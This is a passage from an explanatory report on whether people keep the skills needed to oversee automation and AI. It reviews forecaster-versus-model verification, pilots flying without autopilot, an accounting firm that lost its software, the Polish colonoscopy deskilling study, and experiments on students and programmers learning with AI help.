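On ordinary days, local forecasters have also struggled to beat a good blend of automated forecasts. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* compared official temperature and rain forecasts at 29 US locations with a simple average of model output statistics (MOS) forecasts from several models. The average matched or beat the forecasters at nearly every location. The forecasters did best on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal. Cliff Mass, a meteorologist at the University of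 Washington, later found that the National Blend of Models was at least as good as the official forecast up to a week ahead. Mass (2018) concluded that human forecasters, on average, cannot beat the best objective systems.

Jeffrey Shrader, an environmental economist at Columbia University, seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. According to BBC Science Focus' *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (2026), he is finding in his current research that forecasts compiled by meteorologists are on average 20 percent more accurate than those taken straight from statistical models. He credits local knowledge, such as how a valley funnels the wind. In an interview for Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), he said people improve even on cutting-edge computer forecasts.

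Much of the conflict disappears when the comparisons are set out by baseline.

| Source | What forecasters had to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues, heavy rain | Raw American models | Forecasters 20–40% better |
| Novak and colleagues, heavy rain | Raw European model | Forecasters 5–15% better |
| Novak and colleagues, maximum temperature | MOS from one model | Forecasters 4–9% better |
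| Novak and colleagues, heavy rain | Bias-corrected blend | No significant difference |
| *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* | Average of MOS from several models | Blend as good or better at nearly all sites |
| Mass | National Blend | Blend as good or better |
| Shrader | "Statistical models", type not given | Forecasters 20% better |

Forecasters beat single models but lose their advantage over corrected combinations of models. Shrader's result fits this pattern if his baseline was a single model's statistical output, although 20 percent would still be a large gain. If his baseline was the National Blend, he and Mass disagree. The size of the gain also depends on how accuracy is measured. A 20 percent reduction in the average squared error is only about an 11 percent reduction in its square root, the typical error in degrees.

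The Australian Bureau of Meteorology found that forecasters and guidance may be predicting different things, which is another reason for caution. Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) report in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* that the Bureau's automated wind forecasts gave a typical wind at each hour. Its forecasters had been entering something closer to the strongest sustained wind within the hour, because they needed it for warnings. Until the Bureau defined the two quantities separately, either forecast could look wrong when judged against the other quantity.

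The Bureau's comparisons have also supported more automation. Its temperature forecasts gained more than a day of skill after it automated them almost fully. For example, a forecast for three days ahead became at least as accurate as the old one for two days ahead. Less editing also gave forecasters more time to help emergency services and other users make decisions.

### What an average score hides

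Average accuracy may be the wrong way to judge an overseer, because large errors in the guidance are rare. Harold Brooks of the US National Severe Storms Laboratory pointed out that in 1993 one version of MOS was within 5°F of the true temperature 85 percent of the time, and within 10°F more than 98 percent of the time. A forecaster predicting the year's 730 maximum and minimum temperatures therefore had perhaps 14 chances to make a big difference.

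In *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, Brooks imagines two forecasters. One moves every imperfect MOS forecast one degree in the right direction. The other changes MOS only when it is wrong by more than 10°F, and then issues exactly the right temperature. The first improves the standard error score by 17.4 percent and the second by 11.1 percent. An organisation that ranked them by average accuracy would wrongly keep the first, whose changes no one would notice, instead of the second, who removed every serious mistake.

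Snellman found that between March and September 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28 percent of the occasions when cloud at airports came below 1,000 feet, compared with 11 percent for the automated guidance, MOS. The service's standard scoring method rated the two about equal because low cloud, which matters a great deal to pilots, is uncommon and had little effect on the score.

### Hurricane forecasts and AI models

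AI weather models learn patterns from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations. The US National Hurricane Center tested them before first using them in live forecasting in 2025. A National Weather Service (2026) interview with Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer, describes the testing. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model beat the centre's official track forecast at nearly every range in the 2025 Atlantic season.

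The centre's own review, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), gives a slightly narrower result. DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, which covers six of the eight ranges the centre forecasts. The official forecast beat every other model in the comparison, including the blends that forecasters normally rely on. The comparison left out the season's first two storms because the DeepMind model was not yet available. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) shows the model still ahead of the official track forecast, and of all other public guidance, up to 6 September 2026.

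In the best model's first season, forecasters could not have known that it would be the best, and following it blindly would have been a gamble. That they finished slightly behind it, even though they could see its forecasts, is therefore weak evidence that they subtracted value. The European Centre's AI model also predicted tracks well that year, but it had no skill in predicting how strong a hurricane would become. In its training data, hurricanes often weakened too quickly. A forecaster who trusted its wind speeds because its tracks were good would have been badly wrong.

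The forecasters' judgment was valuable in October 2025, when Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica. The models disagreed widely, and the main American one had the storm turning away too early. According to a presentation by NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, the centre predicted four days before landfall that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, and its track was only 11 nautical miles off. DeepMind's model did about as well as the centre, or slightly better, over the whole storm. The forecasters had to work out which guidance to reject, but they could tell from the disagreement that some of it was wrong, a warning that an overseer with only one source would not get.

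Human forecasters have had a clearer advantage over older models in predicting hurricane intensity. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) gives an average error of 7.7 knots for official 24-hour forecasts. Average errors for individual physical and statistical models ranged from about 8.9 to 11.1 knots, although the models did not all cover the same set of forecasts. However, Local 10 reported that DeepMind's model beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times in 2025.

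AI weather models are weakest where a human check would matter most. In May 2026, researchers in Germany and Switzerland found that AI models predicted record-breaking events less accurately than a physics-based model, according to BBC Science Focus. The AI models consistently underestimated record heat, and their errors grew as events became more extreme. A model that learns from past weather has few or no examples of weather beyond the record.

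A forecaster can catch this kind of error without being able to predict a record heatwave unaided. It may be enough to know that AI models tend to underestimate such events and to check the physics-based model. This safeguard works only while agencies keep running physics-based models and forecasters keep looking at them. Forecasters at Germany's weather service have been checking its new AI model against physics-based models as part of their daily work since September 2025, according to *AICON* (2026).

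### What forecasters say about relying on AI

Between October 2021 and July 2023, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues asked 29 National Weather Service forecasters how they felt about AI in forecasting. None opposed it, although the resulting paper, *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (2024), notes that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet. Several worried that AI would miss extreme or rare events because its training data contained so few. Some also feared that people would come to trust a tool and then use it in conditions unlike those it was trained on, which one forecaster called "my biggest fear".

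Many also feared that AI would replace them or push them out of the forecasting process, but the researchers do not list loss of skill among the main concerns. The forecasters did want "hands-on experience", but by this they meant trying out the AI products before judging them. The worry about lost practice comes mainly from senior figures such as Snellman and the meteorologist Lance Bosart. Bosart argued in 2003, as Novak and colleagues summarise it, that forecasters' ability to recognise when to depart from guidance may atrophy as automation grows. People may not notice their own skill fading, so the forecasters' silence is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

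The interviews revealed gaps in forecasters' knowledge of the AI adviser. Several believed that AI models keep learning from each forecast, when developers usually train a model once and retrain it only occasionally. At least one thought AI was free of human bias. Forecasters can also be too sceptical. McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* describes a 2024 experiment in which forecasters and researchers rated three AI models and a conventional one on their forecasts for a week ahead. They preferred the conventional model more often than its measured accuracy justified, probably because its maps showed more realistic detail.

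### Why the records cannot isolate the forecaster's skill

Forecasts have improved greatly since Snellman's warning. The Weather Prediction Center's score for forecasting heavy rain a day ahead doubled between 1960 and 2012, and by then a seven-day temperature forecast was as accurate as a three-day forecast had been in the late 1980s. Errors in official forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 percent over the past couple of decades. Forecasters came to depend more on models over the same period, so this dependence has not made the public's forecasts worse overall.

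The records do not show whether forecasters kept their skill, because nearly all of them score the forecaster and the guidance together. Suppose the guidance is off by 4 degrees on average and forecasters reduce the error to 3. Thirty years later, the guidance is off by 2 degrees and forecasters reduce the error to 1.9. The public gets a much better forecast, but the share of the guidance's error that forecasters remove has shrunk from 25 percent to 5 percent. The scores would be the same whether the forecasters had lost skill or the guidance now corrected the easy errors itself and left only those that nobody can predict.

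Novak and colleagues came closer to measuring error detection when they looked at the rare occasions in 2012 when forecasters changed a MOS temperature by 8°F or more. These changes usually went in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for small changes. But the result leaves out the days when MOS was badly wrong and forecasters didn't change it. An overseer who steps in only when the error is obvious can score very well on this measure and still miss most errors.

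Brooks suggested testing whether forecasters can tell on which days they can add value. Agencies that have archived both the guidance and the forecasters' own forecasts could do part of this now, by finding every day when the guidance was wrong by more than 10°F and counting how often the forecaster corrected most of the error. A decline in that share over the decades would suggest that forecasters had become worse at detecting errors, though the remaining large errors may also have become harder to spot. The archives cannot be used to measure how well forecasters perform unaided, because the forecasters had always seen the guidance first.

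Even a reassuring result might not carry over to other kinds of AI oversight. Forecasters find out within days whether they were right to overrule the guidance, and they can usually compare several models. Someone who reviews an AI's loan decisions may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Recent staff cuts may provide a better test of how much forecasters' experience matters. In 2025 more than 1,000 people left NOAA, including dozens of senior meteorologists. A National Weather Service spokesperson told BBC Science Focus that the performance of its weather model "shows no evidence of degradation", but this doesn't show how well forecasters check the model's guidance. Researchers could compare how much forecasters improve on the same guidance in offices that lost many experienced staff and offices that lost few.

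They would have to allow for other effects of the cuts. In April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City after the afternoon forecast had given no chance of any. Several weather balloon launches in the region had been missed or delayed that morning, possibly because of staff shortages. Missing balloon data can mislead both the model and the forecaster, so even a very experienced forecaster might not have predicted the tornadoes.

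## Tests of pilots, accountants and doctors working without their tools

Forecast archives don't show how well people perform without their tools, but researchers can test this directly by taking the tools away. Aviation researchers did this with airline pilots years before anyone tried it with doctors who use medical AI. Cockpit computers now do much of the steering and navigating that pilots once did, but pilots still have to take over when the equipment fails.

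### Pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew some stages with the autopilot and others by hand, into an airport that most of them had never used. In another part of the test, they navigated without the flight management computer, which normally stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. A copilot working with the researchers did what the pilots asked but did not point out problems.

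The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, without the autopilot or any computed steering cues, they strayed from their course on 1 of 48 assignments and from their altitude on 5. With the autopilot, they never strayed from their course and strayed from their altitude once. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which is a busy maneuver. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while doing this. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids off.

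The pilots did worse at navigation. Fifteen of the 16 could tune in a radio beacon and 15 could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the older equipment. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three went below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without making any of the recorded navigation errors.

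The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument faults, and then made three instruments give false readings.

| Faulty reading | Said something was wrong | Visibly checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but 15 of the 16 still followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because airlines train them on a few familiar failures.

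Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots had lost the habit of keeping track of the flight in their heads. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, but 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand without steering cues. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. That estimate is rough because the sample had only 16 pilots, and the inattentive ones might have navigated badly before they ever used a computer.

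The researchers had no earlier measurements of these pilots, so the study shows that their skills were weak but not that they had declined. Casner's team cite a 1971 experiment as evidence of forgetting, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their grasp of the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

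### Recent practice and steady hands

A larger study was less reassuring about hand-flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. About half flew short-haul routes on the Airbus A320, and half long-haul routes on the larger A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reanalysed the same flights and reported that short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days, and long-haul pilots only two to four.

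Each pilot flew a ten-minute simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and steering cues failed eight minutes before touchdown. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, their typical error in height was 0.31 to 0.41 of a division on the instrument's scale, depending on their style of flying, compared with 0.17 to 0.18 for short-haul pilots. The type of route predicted performance better than total flying hours or years since flight school. The long-haul captains had flown about 15,000 hours on average and the short-haul first officers about 3,400, so more flying experience did not make up for a lack of recent landings.

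The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they used different standards. Casner's team counted an error in following the landing path only when the needle reached the end of its scale. By that standard, most of the long-haul pilots' deviations in the Munich test would probably not have counted as errors. Casner's study also had no better-practised group to compare with its 747 pilots, so a moderate loss of precision would have been hard to see. Hand-flying seems to get rougher without practice but usually remains adequate. The Munich test involved little navigation and no hidden instrument faults, so it could not show whether mental skills fade faster than hand-flying.

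The aircraft may explain part of the gap. The A340 is less agile than the A320 and approaches the runway faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that pilots cannot fly them identically. The 2016 paper's subtitle also overstates the result by claiming that automation erodes flying skills. Pilots on both fleets have autopilots, and long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are long. The study is still good evidence that pilots who practice less fly less precisely, whatever the reason for their lack of practice.

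Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills have weakened. In a study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate.

### An accounting firm that removed its software

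The pilots still used some of their manual skills on every flight, but the accountants in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) left almost all of one difficult task to software for seven years. They worked at a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees, called AccComp in the study.

The task was tracking clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. These lose value each year, and the amount a company records in its accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Accountants have to track the difference, because a gap that builds up over several years is hard to trace. In 2008 AccComp adopted software that did all the calculations and produced finished tax reports. One experienced accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". When the tax office asked questions, a colleague pasted in the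 answers the software suggested. AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, but did not test whether they were learning anything.

In 2015 managers removed the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. The replacement could not do the task, and the accountant responsible for the others' knowledge soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, because the staff had not realised that this needed doing or that the software had been doing it. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker to find and correct the errors, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

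The staff had therefore lost their knowledge of which steps the work involved, as well as speed or accuracy, so they could not see that one was missing. People outside the firm noticed because they had a balance sheet to examine, but someone turned down for a loan usually has no document showing that the reviewer skipped a step.

The case includes both deskilling and never-skilling. The accountant who praised the software had handled fixed assets for years before the firm adopted it. Two of her colleagues joined at about that time and never learned the harder parts of the task, although they were legally responsible for many clients' records.

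The accountants recovered their skills by studying tax law, working out the software's methods from old client files and attending training that managers had now made compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the software was removed, their skills were clearly improving. They could relearn gradually because they could still correct a balance sheet months later, which is rarely possible with a missed diagnosis.

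Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based their account on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at AccComp, and on the companies' public documents. They did not test anyone's skill, and they came across the case by chance during a broader study of automation, so the case cannot show how common such losses are. The software seems to have worked almost perfectly for seven years. The harm came when managers withdrew it without finding out whether anyone could do its work. Staff had stopped checking its reports, so they would probably have passed a wrong one, but the study records no case in which they received one.

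### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known test of unaided skill after exposure to AI comes from Poland. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, computer scientist Catherine Menon said it provided the first real-world data that might indicate deskilling from AI in diagnostic colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in the Polish study marked suspicious areas on the doctor's screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate:

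$$\text{adenoma detection rate} = \frac{\text{colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma}}{\text{all colonoscopies}}.$$

Doctors use the adenoma detection rate because nobody knows how many adenomas they missed. It is a useful substitute because a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention, but it also depends on how many patients have an adenoma. If 40 percent of patients have one and the doctor finds at least one in 71 percent of those patients, the detection rate is 28.4 percent. It would fall to 22.4 percent if the doctor found one in only 56 percent of those patients. It would fall by about the same amount if the doctor's skill stayed the same but only 32 percent of patients had an adenoma.

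*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The centres were part of a larger trial in which the AI, once introduced, was switched on or off at random by date. The comparison covers the three months before the introduction and the three months after, but leaves out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

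Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance variation between patients is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the true effect could be quite small or nearly twice as large as the one observed.

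It is less clear whether patients were harmed. Doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, per colonoscopy (0.062 before and 0.063 after). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they give no sign that doctors had begun to miss the most dangerous growths.

### Did the patients or the workload change?

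The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59 between the two periods, which would tend to lower the detection rate because adenomas are much more common in older people. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which would tend to raise the rate. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the AI arrived, equivalent to a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 percent to about 21.5 percent. Differences in age and sex therefore do not explain the result.

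Other differences between the patients might explain the fall in detection. The records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy in 37 percent of cases, and the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest. The number of adenomas in patients who had at least one stayed almost the same, at 1.91 and 1.92, as expected if fewer patients had adenomas and doctors were finding them as well as before. If doctors were missing more individual growths, that number should have fallen a little, but the sample is too small to rule out such a fall.

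Workload is a more serious objection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may find less. Budzyń's team explain that Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. Since these extra patients partly replaced screening patients whom the study did not count, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies counted.

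That explanation weakens the objection about tiredness but strengthens the one about patients, because people who had been on a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centres had seen earlier. The researchers accept that the suspension could have distorted the comparison. They also had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, which would have shown whether doctors were hurrying.

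On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3 percent. That was higher than the 22.4 percent they found without it in the same months, although a gap of that size could easily be chance. But it was lower than the 28.4 percent they found before the AI arrived. If nothing else had changed, introducing the AI would have lowered the detection rate even on days when doctors used it.

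Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have made doctors worse at working without it, and that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with a weakened control group. A change in patients or working conditions that lowered detection on all days would produce the same pattern. The researchers could have separated these explanations by using data from similar Polish clinics that did not introduce AI that winter, but they had no such data. Randomly assigning AI by date does not separate them, because the main comparison is between two periods.

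### Was it lost skill?

Nineteen doctors are few, and the change was uneven. The published counts give the following unaided detection rates.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

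Without centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.6. The result also depends heavily on the study's five female doctors, whose combined rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two thirds of them patients of the five women.

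Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at centres 1 and 3 could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. But regression to the mean would also tend to raise unusually low rates, and the rates at centres 2 and 4 fell slightly. So it may better explain why the fall was concentrated in two centres than why there was a fall at all.

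Osmani also doubted that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The researchers argue that the short period makes it unlikely that the doctors' skills had drifted for some unrelated reason. But the short period also makes deskilling less likely, because skills that are stable over three months should not fade much from three months of partial AI use. The doctors also still practiced without AI, which was off for 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, an average of 34 per doctor.

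The doctors seem more likely to have made less effort than to have forgotten their technique. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and thought overreliance was part of the cause. The paper likewise suggests that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. The doctors always knew whether the AI was on, so they could have relaxed when it was off without having lost any ability. A drop in effort would matter to patients, but a hospital might be able to reverse it much faster than a loss of skill.

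In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may have shifted their attention. With software looking for growths, a doctor might concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. That could be a good use of the doctor's time, but the study recorded no improvement elsewhere to show this was happening. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

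In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that doctors wait for the software's markings instead of searching systematically. They cited an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the bowel lining when AI was helping. They pointed out that the detection rate excludes sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth linked to cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that the effect could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. But they described their own study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials "to determine whether this effect is genuine".

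By contrast, Okumura and colleagues followed colonoscopy performance over a longer period and found no sign of deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Okumura's team have since accepted that the question needs larger and longer studies. Good detection with the software running would not settle whether doctors had kept their skills, because the software can make up for what a doctor misses.

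The Polish records justify running a proper trial, but they are weak evidence that AI makes doctors lose their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a randomised crossover trial, in which doctors would spend one period with AI and another without it, in random order. The trial would need to test them unaided after each period, and some would have to go without AI entirely for several months.

### Better assisted results and clinicians' fears

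Patients can benefit from AI even if doctors' unaided skill declines. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, reported by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists who used AI found 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without AI. False alarms were no more common in the AI group, and earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent.

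The trial provides far stronger evidence than the Polish study because it assigned women to the two groups at random. But it measured radiologists working with AI and did not measure how well they read scans without it. The 44 percent cut in reading is a benefit, but it also gives radiologists much less practice, which could weaken their skills.

In the Swedish trial, AI raised detection by 6.7 points. If the AI were unavailable on 10 percent of days, detection on those days would have to fall by about 60 points to cancel the gain on the other days. Radiologists could therefore lose considerable unaided skill and the hospital would still find more cancers overall. This calculation assumes that results with the AI stay as good as they were in the trial, but they might not if radiologists who read fewer scans gradually become worse at correcting the AI.

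In a 2026 survey, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians said they feared losing skill. These answers show only that they are worried. The 30 airline pilots overrated their skills, and the accountants did not know what they had forgotten, so people's own impressions are a poor guide to whether they have lost skill or kept it.

### Unaided skill and the tool's mistakes

A doctor who has become worse at colonoscopy without AI has not necessarily become worse at catching the AI's errors. The software can miss an adenoma or mark healthy tissue. To catch a missed adenoma, the doctor has to keep searching the unmarked parts of the screen, which is close to working unaided. Rejecting a false marking only requires judging tissue the software has already marked, so a doctor who had lost the habit of searching could still do it well.

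The fall in Poland, if AI caused it, therefore raises more concern about missed adenomas than about false markings. Budzyń's team did not record how often doctors found a growth that the AI had overlooked, or how often they rejected a marking. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors were more likely to mistake healthy tissue for a growth when AI was helping. An unaided test would not have revealed this effect.

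Casner's test with the faulty altimeter came closer to measuring error detection, because the pilots had a wrong reading in front of them and correct ones elsewhere in the cockpit. All 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five did not visibly check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did check. These pilots went wrong by continuing to follow an instrument they already had reason to doubt, which a test of how well they fly without automation would not have revealed.

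## Randomized experiments on learning with AI help

The pilots and doctors in those tests had learned their jobs years before the tests took away their tools. Many future overseers will train with AI from the start, as some trainees already do, and later practice cannot preserve any skill they never acquire. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of graduate medical trainees in which 85.5 percent said they used AI tools for purposes such as clinical decision support, while 97.1 percent had received no formal teaching about AI.

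Never-skilling is easier to study by experiment than deskilling. Researchers can take people who don't yet know something, give AI help to a random subset, and then test everyone without it. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in scores should come from the AI and not from the kind of people who choose to use it.

### School students with a chatbot or a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 and covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without notes, laptops or AI. Every exam problem closely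 resembled a practice problem.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given the tutor the correct answers and common student mistakes.

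| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Chatbot | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no detectable difference) |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both AI groups were learning more. The students also misjudged the effect of the AI. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

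Based on the paper's standard errors, the chatbot could have lowered exam scores by anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent, while the tutor's effect could have ranged from a 9 percent loss to a 7 percent gain. So the tutor prevented most or all of the harm, but its users had apparently learned no more than students with a textbook, despite doing more than twice as well in practice.

The chatbot was also right only 51 percent of the time when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Its wrong answers lowered students' practice scores, but its faulty reasoning had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. The students therefore don't seem to have learned wrong methods from it, which Tsim and colleagues would call "mis-skilling". More likely, they copied the answers and learned little from them. Arithmetic errors, which students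 should find easier to spot, lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, so the students either could not catch the chatbot's mistakes or did not try.

The exam took place in the same lesson as the practice, so it measured what students learned from one practice period, not what they knew months later. The experiment also cannot show exactly why the tutor was safer than the chatbot, because the tutor both withheld solutions and had the correct ones to work from, and the chatbot did neither.

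### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 adults who already programmed, most of them for a living. Participants had to use Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps Python programs do several things at once and that none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code on request.

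Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. Anthropic is an AI company, and the research came out of its fellowship programme. The paper itself gives a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points. Either way, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The Turkish experiment also reports a loss of 17 percent, but its students lost only about 5 points out of 100.

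The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). The gap between the groups was largest for debugging and smallest for reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups had read plenty of Trio code, but people without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people something about the library. If this explanation is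 right, people whose assistant writes correct code miss the experience that teaches them to recognise incorrect code. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators.

Of the skills these experiments tested, debugging is the closest to oversight, because a person who reviews AI-written code has to notice errors and work out their causes. But the debugging result is tentative, since the researchers had not planned to compare types of question and the quiz had only 14 questions. A debugging question presumably also alerts people that there is a fault, whereas an overseer first has to suspect one. On the quiz, the AI group showed less of the knowledge they would need to check Trio code, but the quiz did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they would have missed.

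Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
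| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. Those who handed over the debugging scored lowest, but they may have been struggling from the start. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts might have scored well anyway. Each row has only two to seven people, so the table is more useful for deciding what to test next than for advising people on how to use AI.

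### Experiments in which AI users learned more

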